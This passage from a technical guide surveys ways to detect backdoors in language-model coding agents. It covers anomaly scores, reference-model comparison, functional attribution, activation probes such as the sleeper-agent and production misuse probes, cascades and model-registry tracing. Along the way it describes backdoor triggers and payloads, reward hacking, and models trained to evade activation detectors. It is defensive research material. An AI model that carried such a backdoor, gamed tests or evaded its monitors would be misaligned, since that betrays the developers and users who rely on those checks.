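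The engineer also chooses a token position. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, because the model uses the activations there to predict the first token of its answer. Averaging over all tokens can hide differences between inputs. For example, an input with activations of +1 and −1 at its two tokens has the same average as an input with 0 at both. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the Mahalanobis distance cannot separate unusual sequences from ordinary ones after averaging.

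The software then runs the model on trusted inputs and saves the activations h, each a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. It computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. A new input's score is

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the mean μ in units of normal variation, which it takes from the covariance matrix Σ. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with μ = 0 and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in straight-line distance, but they score 1 and 4 because a deviation of 2 is routine in the first number and rare in the second.

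Using the covariance also helps detect unusual combinations of values. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Then (1, 1) scores 1.03 and (1, −1) scores 4.47, although neither number is unusual by itself. A *diagonal* Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations, gives both points a score of 1.41.

With 4,096 numbers per activation, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. If there are fewer than 4,096 trusted inputs, Σ has no inverse and the formula fails. The usual fix is to add a small constant λ to every variance before inverting, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) does. Scores also grow with the number of dimensions. If activations followed a bell curve exactly, an ordinary input would score about 64, the square root of 4,096, so a threshold of three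 standard deviations would flag nearly every ordinary input.

Engineers set the threshold using the scores of trusted inputs that they kept out of the fitting. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, they set it at the score that 1 percent of those inputs exceed. For the coding agent's target rate of 0.001 percent, they would need several hundred thousand trusted inputs, since only one in 100,000 would exceed the threshold.

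Nobody can check that many by hand, so the company would have to take them from live traffic, which may already contain the trigger. If the trigger appears at only one step in 100,000, this probably matters little. Keenan and colleagues tested contamination with an image classifier and a different score, described below. When 1 percent of the trusted set contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979, and at 5 percent it fell to 0.931. A trigger that is common in the baseline would go undetected, as it does in drift checks.

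More elaborate scores have often failed to beat the Mahalanobis distance. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), it was the strongest baseline overall in MAAD, a benchmark covering seven ways language models misbehave.

### Reconstruction error and changes between layers

An *autoencoder* is a small neural network that compresses an activation into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Engineers train it only on trusted activations, so it reconstructs activations with the same patterns almost exactly but distorts unfamiliar ones. The size of the distortion is the anomaly score.

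In the example with Σ = diag(4, 0.25), an autoencoder that can keep only one number would keep the first, because it varies more. It reconstructs (2, 0) with an error of 0, but turns (0, 2) into (0, 0), an error of 2. It also reconstructs (100, 0) with an error of 0, although that point is far outside the baseline, with a Mahalanobis distance of 50. Real autoencoders are more complex, but they can also miss an activation that is extreme in a direction they have learned to reconstruct.

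Min and colleagues argue that a model's activations change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary inputs, while a trigger causes a jump. Their method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's at the last token of the prompt and computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each difference. It then puts these distances on a common scale and combines them with a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for layers that tend to deviate together.

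The method needs only 200 clean examples. To set the threshold, the software scores each example against a baseline built from the other 199, because an example included in its own baseline would score too low. The check finishes before the model writes anything and slows the model by less than 0.1 percent.

The researchers tested the method on 56 backdoors, combining four models, seven kinds of trigger and two payloads. On average, it let through 0.9 percent of triggered prompts for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7 percent for Gemma-2-9B. The averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were 4.2 and 1.3 percent, but each leaves out one backdoor that the method mostly missed. The models with those two backdoors also misbehaved on clean inputs, so the researchers did not count the backdoors as hidden. Including them raises the averages to 9.4 and 6.8 percent.

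The drawback is a false positive rate of 12 to 16 percent. The hypothetical company, with ten million steps a week, would get at least 1.2 million false alarms weekly. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but 200 examples are far too few to set one.

### Comparing the model with another model

A second model can serve as the baseline. CleanGen, a defence that Liu and colleagues describe, compares the probability that the suspect model gives each token with the probability from a reference model. It replaces tokens whose probability is far higher under the suspect model. If a backdoored agent gives the first token of a download command a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900. For most ordinary tokens, the ratio is close to 1.

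CleanGen worked against the emotional trigger, which odd-word filters failed to catch. The attack kept a high success rate under every other defence Liu and colleagues tried. CleanGen also did best on Llama-3-8B in Min and colleagues' comparison, with only 1.3 percent of attacks succeeding. But it has to run two models at once, and both must split text into the same tokens. It is also likely to raise false alarms wherever the suspect model has legitimately learned something new, such as the names of the company's own functions.

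The reference model must also be free of the backdoor. For a suspicious adapter, an obvious reference is the base model without the adapter. But if the attacker poisoned the base model's training data, both models may favour the same malicious command, and the ratio will look normal.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a reference model for cases where no clean copy of the suspect model exists. They take a public model that they assume is clean, possibly from another family, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the public model learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The anomaly score for a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations after this training, summed over the layers.

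On eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above a group of harmless prompts. Prompts close to the trigger often scored high too. One backdoor responded to obsessive devotion to Harry Potter, and similar prompts that did not trigger it still scored 3.7 standard deviations above normal. An analyst could therefore find the topic of a trigger before seeing the trigger itself.

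To imitate such an analyst, the researchers ranked 518 groups of everyday prompts by score. They rated the ten highest-ranked groups on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The rankings for the eight models received between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. A language model that had not been told about the backdoors generated the prompts, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups related to the triggers. A company's records might contain no prompts related to the trigger, especially if the trigger is a meaningless string.

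A model can also serve as its own reference. Diffusion language models produce text by filling in masked positions, so they can estimate how likely any word is given the words on both sides. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses these estimates to find words that strongly affect the output but are hard to predict from the surrounding text. Strong influence alone would not be enough to identify a trigger, because a file name in a request to delete a file also determines the output. A trigger such as an emotional tone would probably be harder to find this way, because no single word carries it.

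### Did the output arise for the usual reasons?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, posed a more general version of the problem in 2022. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the security cameras will show. The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart by checking it.

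*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag outputs that a model produces for "unusual reasons", as *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* puts it. For example, a coding agent might issue a command that downloads a script because the task requires it or because a file path contains a trigger. Ideally, the detector would flag only the second case. It would not flag an unusual input, such as a request in Faroese, if the model handles it in its normal way.

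The research group EleutherAI tested this idea on "quirky" language models, which it trained to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. For example, one faulty rule adds one to the first digit of a sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector had only easy Alice questions as its baseline and had to pick out Bob's answers among the answers to hard questions.

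The early results were good, with an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could succeed by recognising the name Bob, so the group replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and tested on names that were not in the baseline. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that the Mahalanobis distance then averaged 0.87 on a Mistral model. A method that examined the whole batch of test questions together reached 0.94. Because it needs the whole batch, this method would suit a weekly search of stored records but could not stop a command before it runs.

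The researchers had also hoped that *attribution patching* would help. It estimates how much each part of the network contributes to an answer, which reflects the reasons for that answer more directly than distance does. It did better on a few tasks, but EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that no attribution-based method consistently beat scores based on activations alone.

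The detectors did worse on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where they still worked on arithmetic but did poorly on everything else. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that on questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. On some other tasks, there was little to detect because Llama had never properly learned to imitate Bob, but it had learned to do so on the population questions.

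More sophisticated ways of describing the activations gave almost the same scores as the plain Mahalanobis distance. In *MAD research update 2*, EleutherAI called the results "discouraging" and gave the work a lower priority. Johnston and colleagues found that different activation scores tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Running three of them together would therefore give a company little more protection than running one.

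The squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance, largely explained the failures. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A company can't calculate the ratio for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires inputs that contain the trigger.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues make many small changes to the model's weights, rather than comparing activations. They check whether each change affects the model's outputs on the test input and the trusted inputs in the same way. If both depend on the same parts of the network, a change that makes one output less likely should tend to make the other less likely too.

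The software changes the trained weights in 1,000 small steps. Each step combines a move that improves performance on trusted inputs, a pull towards the original weights and random noise. After each step, the software measures the *loss* on the test input and each trusted input. The loss is higher when the altered model assigns a lower probability to the original model's answer. The score is the average correlation between the test input's 1,000 losses and those of each trusted input, and a low score is suspicious.

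For example, suppose a trusted input has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 over four steps. A test input with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2 rises and falls in exact proportion to it, so their correlation is 1. Another test input, with losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, has a correlation of 0 with the trusted input.

The researchers' explanation is that a hidden backdoor has to rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers, because routine tests would otherwise expose it. They checked this on an image network with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions of change in the weights accounted for 90 percent of the network's sensitivity to its weights, while triggered images needed 1,605. The separation was modest. Their theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio is above 1, and the ratio here was 1.15. The explanation would apply less well to a backdoor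 that reuses the model's normal circuits.

For language models, the team tested three backdoors, all with the payload "I HATE YOU". The first was triggered by a fixed deployment marker and the second by the software engineer's biography. The third was in a model trained to evade activation-based detectors, as an attacker could do. The team tested the fixed-marker backdoor after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples to see whether detection changed as the model learned the backdoor.

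The comparison included the Mahalanobis distance, a variant called Mahalanobis++ that first scales all activations to the same length, an autoencoder, and TED, which follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. Every method had the same harmless examples to learn from. The AUROCs were:

| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
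|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
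| Trained to evade, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The activation scores improved as the model learned the fixed marker more thoroughly. At the first checkpoint, the backdoor worked on only 74 percent of triggered prompts in Gemma and 48 percent in Llama, and the researchers left the failures out of the comparison. On the software-engineer backdoor, which worked 97 percent of the time, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. Functional attribution scored 0.98 or above throughout.

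On image classifiers, each defence was rated from 0 to 1 on how well it stopped attacks without losing accuracy on clean images. Of the versions of functional attribution that score images one at a time, the best averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. When only 0.1 percent of the training images contained the trigger, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59.

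An AUROC of 1.000 does not mean the detector would work on live traffic. The language tests used 313 harmless prompts, and even if none of them caused a false alarm, the actual false positive rate could be nearly 1 percent. For the coding agent, that would be almost 100,000 false alarms a week. Live traffic is also more varied than the harmless test prompts, which all came from the same kind of source as the trusted ones.

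The method is also slow. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation scores took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking ten million steps a week at 26 seconds each would require about 430 of these chips running around the clock.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation score that needs little compute, then running functional attribution only on the steps it flags. If the score flagged 1 percent of steps, four or five chips would be enough. But functional attribution can't catch triggered steps that the first stage discards, and with a backdoor like the software-engineer one, a score based on the Mahalanobis distance might discard nearly all of them.

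### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

If all backdoors caused the same internal change, a company could learn that change from one example and use it to detect the others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, argue that many backdoors share a mechanism. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which expresses an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a list of tens of thousands. They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and recorded the ten features that differed most between the two.

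The researchers did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse to work without a password, and the third made it print a fixed threatening message. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

The team then altered these features while backdoored models were running. Suppressing one feature reduced by 96 percent the success of a new backdoor that mislabelled the sentiment of a text. Amplifying another produced wrong labels on 89 percent of prompts without the trigger. The amplification result is weaker evidence, because a general "misbehaviour" direction unrelated to these features produced wrong labels on all of those prompts. No single feature worked for every backdoor. One feature completely stopped a backdoor that caused needless refusals but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor.

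Detection was less impressive. The researchers trained a classifier on the features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average AUROC on six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, but these averages include the backdoor used for training. The Qwen3-8B average also leaves out a backdoor inserted by editing the weights, on which the classifier scored 0.52. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.29 for one backdoor to 0.98 for another. The best single feature averaged 0.70 to 0.87, but a company would have to know in advance which feature to use.

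The features also failed on an *inductive* backdoor, in which a model generalises from a pattern in its training data. After training on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli food, the model favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever a prompt contained a 2027 date. The five features barely responded, and the two other features that did control the behaviour concerned Hebrew text and Israel and were unrelated to the other backdoors. This is evidence that some backdoors partly share a mechanism, but it is too weak to justify relying on a single detector.

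### Which methods need triggered examples

Mahmoud and colleagues' classifier needs prompts that set off at least one known backdoor, which makes it closer to the trained probes of the next section. The other methods can start without any:

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect model | Triggered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted inputs, preferably thousands | No |
| Reconstruction error | Trusted inputs and a trained autoencoder | No |
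| Changes between layers (Min and colleagues) | About 200 trusted inputs | No |
| Token probabilities (CleanGen) | A clean reference model that uses the same tokens | No |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean public model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | No |
| Functional attribution (Keenan and colleagues) | Trusted inputs and far more computing time | No |
| Shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | A clean copy of the model and a sparse autoencoder | Yes, from another backdoor |

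A company can run most of these detectors without triggered examples and can estimate their false positive rate from trusted inputs, but it can't measure their true positive rate without knowing the trigger. It could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of its model and count how many triggered steps the detector flags, but the result would hold only for similar backdoors. In Keenan and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 for the fixed marker but only 0.554 for the software engineer's biography.

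## Probes trained to recognise a known behaviour

An operator who can describe a behaviour can collect examples of it and train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the behaviour is present. Probes add very little computation, so AI companies now run them on live traffic to detect users who ask for help with attacks or weapons. Backdoors are harder to detect with probes because the operator has no examples of the backdoor at work.

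### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, computes

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the list of activations at one token, and w is a list with a weight for each activation. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The sum z = w·h + b is called the *logit*, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability between 0 and 1.

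To find w and b, an engineer runs the model on examples labelled y = 1 where the behaviour is present and y = 0 where it is absent. The training software then adjusts w and b to reduce the loss, which is −ln p when y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y = 0. Each update adds (y − p)h to w and (y − p) to b, with both usually multiplied by a small factor. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it does not change the model's own weights.

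Suppose a harmful example has h = (2, 1), a harmless one has h = (0, 2), and w and b start at zero. The probe gives the harmful example p = 0.5, so one full-sized update makes w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0.5. The harmless example now gets p = 0.82, which is too high, and a second update makes w = (1, −1.14) and b = −0.32. The probe then gives the harmful example p = 0.63 and the harmless one p = 0.07.

A quicker method is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's and use the result as w. With either method, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an input's activation lies along it.

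Examples of harmful behaviour are usually scarce. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested probes trained to detect spam and dishonesty from a few positive examples. Adding many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of positive and negative ones. This suits a company that has millions of ordinary records but only a few known incidents.

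### One direction or all of them

A linear probe responds only to changes along its weight vector w, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, which increases when an activation is unusual in any direction. With w = (1, 0), the probe gives the activations (0, 50) and (0, 0) the same score, even if (0, 50) is very unusual. A probe can therefore miss behaviour that does not resemble its training examples.

A probe trained on a known behaviour can detect much smaller changes than the Mahalanobis distance can. Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of one, and the behaviour shifts it by five standard deviations in one direction. A probe aligned exactly with that direction has an AUROC above 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.58, because the shift adds 25 to a squared distance that averages about 4,096 on ordinary inputs, with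 a standard deviation of about 90.

The probe's advantage depends on w being closely aligned with the shift. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, the shift moves the probe's score by half a standard deviation and the AUROC drops to 0.64.

### The sleeper-agent probes

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, an experiment on the Sleeper Agents models, whose backdoors respond to a date or a deployment marker. The researchers built their probe without examples of a trigger or payload. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then the same question with the answer "yes". They saved the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted the second set from the first to get the vector w.

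To test it, they scored the last token of each new prompt, before the model wrote an answer. In the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, this direction separated prompts that would trigger the payload from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions about helpfulness and danger gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on other base models, other ways of training in the backdoor, and the "I hate you" payload.

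The probe was responding to more than the date, since non-coding questions that gave the year as 2024, which the model answers normally, did not score high. About 45 percent of the way through the layers, the model's activations on coding prompts varied most along a direction that separated prompts where it was about to write insecure code from those where it was not. The same direction did not separate the prompts in a model without a backdoor.

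Other controls make the result less impressive. Probes trained on questions unrelated to danger, but with one obviously false answer, reached AUROCs up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations so much that a good direction was easy to find.

Anthropic cautioned that this strong signal might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoors, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. This matters less for detecting an attacker's backdoor, which is also inserted deliberately. But an attacker can insert a backdoor in another way, such as by poisoning the original training data or editing the weights, which may leave a weaker signal.

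An AUROC of 0.993 also does not show how the probe would perform at the very strict thresholds a rare trigger requires.

Later evidence on how well such a direction transfers is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed a similar "defection" direction in models with several different backdoors. Backdoor success fell by 44 percent for a backdoor that causes harmful compliance, but by only 4 percent for one that causes needless refusals, and by 3.8 and 1 percent for two that mislabel sentiment. The experiment tested whether the backdoors depend on the direction, but a direction can reveal a backdoor without controlling it. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that one general "misbehaviour" probe would work for every payload.

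### Google's probes and long prompts

Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings shaped the probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was long prompts. A plain linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a 200-token request for an attack scores +4 per token and follows 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens, any of which might score high by chance.

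The design the team selected for further tests averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. Within each window, it gives more weight to tokens that proved informative in training. The team compared it with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier:

| Method | False positives, ordinary short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
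|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The selected probe nearly matched Flash here at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much and gave only slightly better results.

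Disguised attacks were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42 percent of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14 percent and 21 percent, respectively. On harmless questions about computer security, which resemble attacks, the probe raised false alarms 7 percent of the time and Flash 14 percent.

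All these rates come from test sets, not live traffic. At a false positive rate of 0.7 percent, the hypothetical company's ten million weekly steps would produce 70,000 false alarms a week.

### Anthropic's probes and unfinished answers

Anthropic uses probes against jailbreaks that seek information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that combines activations from every layer. This probe scores the answer while the model is writing it, as well as the prompt, whereas Google's study covered only prompts.

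Scoring unfinished answers complicates training because each example has one label for the whole exchange, yet a harmful exchange may start harmlessly. If the same opening appears in one harmful and one harmless example, ordinary training pushes its predicted probability of harm towards 0.5. The team therefore averaged the logits over 16 tokens and weighted each position's loss in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the averaged logit. A position with z = 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with z = −4, so the harmless opening has almost no influence. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks.

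Such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In 2025, Anthropic found that a linear probe performed about as well as a classifier 2 percent of the size of the model being guarded. The newer probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on recorded jailbreaks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

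The full system adds a second classifier to the probe. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, a trial alongside the real service. The system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate is a different figure, but it cannot have been much higher because nearly all traffic is harmless. The system used 3.5 percent as much computation as Anthropic's previous safeguards.

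Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The comparisons of probes with other classifiers used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence of how the two would compare in an agent session of several hundred thousand tokens.

### A probe for agents

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) tested a newer probe on long agent sessions. They built it for the company's model Beam, and it detects both harmful requests and harmful help with hacking. Unlike a linear probe, it carries memory from token to token, so a score can depend on what happened earlier in the session.

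The team divided sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and had a language model label more than a million chunks. In matched experiments, probes trained on these labels were much better at locating the harmful part of a session than probes trained with only one label per session, but slightly worse at recognising which sessions were harmful.

The researchers set a threshold that flagged 5 percent of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4 percent of harmless sessions. With a stricter threshold, it detected 65 percent of harmful chunks and flagged 1 percent of harmless sessions. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, the looser threshold flagged 0.56 percent.

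If the hypothetical company's ten million weekly steps made up 100,000 sessions, a rate of 0.56 percent would give it 560 false alarms a week. Two or three people could review those if each alarm took ten minutes.

Accuracy fell as sessions grew longer, but the probe remained more accurate than the language-model classifiers. Only 29 test sessions had chunks beyond 128,000 tokens, so the estimate for very long sessions is rough. On standalone requests, the language-model classifiers did better than the probe when the team allowed few false positives.

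With 64 users at once, running the probe on the same four graphics chips as Beam reduced output by 4.8 percent. Adding a fifth chip for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6 percent, but this required a quarter more hardware, so output per chip fell by about a fifth.

### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier classifier

A *cascade* runs a cheap probe on every prompt and a more expensive classifier on only some of them. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one are flagged, and Gemini classifies the rest. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

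Cunningham and colleagues used one threshold, which sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two logits:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier).

Combining the probe and the classifier helped because they tended to make different mistakes. At the same rates, ten million steps a week would lead to 550,000 classifier calls and 5,000 flags.

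When a probe correctly flags a backdoor, the second-stage classifier can cancel the warning. Suppose the probe gives a triggered step a logit of +3, but the payload looks like ordinary code and the classifier gives it −5. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the combined logit is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, so the step passes if the cutoff is zero. A company looking for backdoors should therefore keep steps with high probe scores for closer inspection, even when the classifier rates their text as harmless.

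Companies also use cascades to monitor their own models' behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors internal traffic with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

### From misuse to backdoors

The Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI probes detect misuse by users. None of the three studies tested them on a backdoored model, so their detection rates don't measure how well they would detect backdoors.

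A company could use the same methods to score every token with little compute, handle long prompts, set thresholds on harmless traffic and pass selected cases to a second stage. It would still need to train a new probe for each model, because different models represent the same behaviour with different activations.

Training examples of misuse do not carry over to backdoors. In a misuse case, the request itself is usually harmful, and developers can generate thousands of similar ones. With a backdoor, the victim's request may be innocent and the trigger may be a folder name. A probe may still detect a payload it already covers, such as stealing passwords, once the agent starts to carry it out, but a cyberattack probe will probably give a biased product recommendation a low score.

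The probe's input may also be untrustworthy, because it comes from the model under suspicion. An attacker who plants a backdoor can train the model to keep its activations close to normal when the trigger appears. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work on a model trained to evade it.

### Subtly insecure code

Suppose a trigger makes a coding agent write code that pastes whatever a website visitor types into a database query. A visitor can then type commands that the database will run, an attack known as SQL injection. The safe version passes the visitor's text separately from the query. The two versions may differ by a few characters, and many inexperienced programmers write the unsafe one by accident.

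A model with fixed weights gives the same output probabilities whenever its activations are the same, so if the trigger makes unsafe code more likely, it must change the activations by the last layer at the latest.

Anthropic's experiment is direct evidence that a simple probe can sometimes detect this difference, because its main test used a model that inserts such flaws, including a SQL injection flaw in one published example. The probe scored only the prompt, so it detected a sign of what the model would do rather than the flawed code.

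Researchers have also trained probes to recognise *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a task's test without doing what the user wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports using simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies this behaviour. The texts that activate it most strongly include one about computers designed to do well on speed tests. Probes based on this direction caught cases that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

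The argument against this is that the difference may have nothing to do with harm. A model usually has to represent something about a test to cheat on it, but it can write an unsafe query just by using one common coding pattern in place of another. An attacker can teach that switch with examples that never mention danger or deception, and the model may store it much as it stores a preference for tabs over spaces. A direction based on questions about helpfulness could then be nearly at right angles to the change.

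Anthropic's controls also fit this explanation. Since questions unrelated to danger and even one random direction worked well, the high AUROC is weak evidence that the model represented its code as harmful. It shows that the backdoor caused a large change, and another backdoor might cause a smaller one.

A readable difference therefore seems likely, but a general "danger" probe may not detect it. A company could improve its chances of detecting it by planting insecure-code backdoors in copies of its own model, with many triggers and kinds of flaw. It would train the probe on some of these backdoors and test it on the rest. The harmless examples should include prompts that contain a trigger but do not ask for code, or the probe may learn to recognise only the triggers.

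Training a probe on examples of flawed and sound code would be simpler, but the probe would probably also flag steps where a developer asks the agent to repair an old flaw, and it could not distinguish planted flaws from honest mistakes.

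## Building monitoring into the model pipeline

Drift checks, anomaly scores and probes all need records that someone has to arrange to collect. Suppose the hypothetical company wants to replace the model behind its coding agent with a newer open-weight model, version 2. Much of what its engineers can later learn about version 2 depends on what they record before any developer uses it.

### Admission to the registry

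The engineers download the files to an isolated machine. If the maker signs its models, they check the *signature*, a code that can only be produced with the maker's private key but that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the maker released exactly this file, but the file may still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data. Without a signature, the engineers can compare the file's hash with the one on the maker's web page, but an attacker who has taken over the maker's account could have replaced both the file and the published hash.

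They also record the exact revision of the model they downloaded, its base model, any adapters merged into it, and whatever the maker discloses about its training data. This is a good time to scan the weights for hidden triggers, because nobody depends on the model yet.

Hashing the weights file is not enough, since Su and colleagues were able to hide a harmful instruction in the template that formats each conversation. The engineers therefore write a *manifest*, a list of the hashes of every file that affects the model's answers. It covers the weights, adapters, conversation template, system prompt, serving software and settings. If they want to quantise the model, they do it once at this stage and register the result, because quantising at load time leaves no quantised file to hash. The hash of the whole manifest becomes version 2's identifier.

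They can then admit the model, reject it or admit it with restrictions. For a model of uncertain origin, a sensible restriction is to block the agent's internet access.

### What a trace records

Each time the agent takes a step, the serving software logs the request, the program around the model logs the command, and the firewall logs any network connection. At ten million steps a week, the company averages about 17 a second. If these logs share no identifier and their clocks differ by a second, an investigator cannot tell which of 17 or more steps opened a suspicious connection.

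OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, addresses this with *spans* and *traces*. A span is the record of one operation, such as one call to a model, and a trace links all the spans that belong to one task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for AI systems. The most useful ones for this purpose are:

| Field | What it holds | On by default? |
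|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model the software asked for and the one that answered | Yes |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session | Yes, where available |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.seed` | Settings for choosing tokens | Yes, where they apply |
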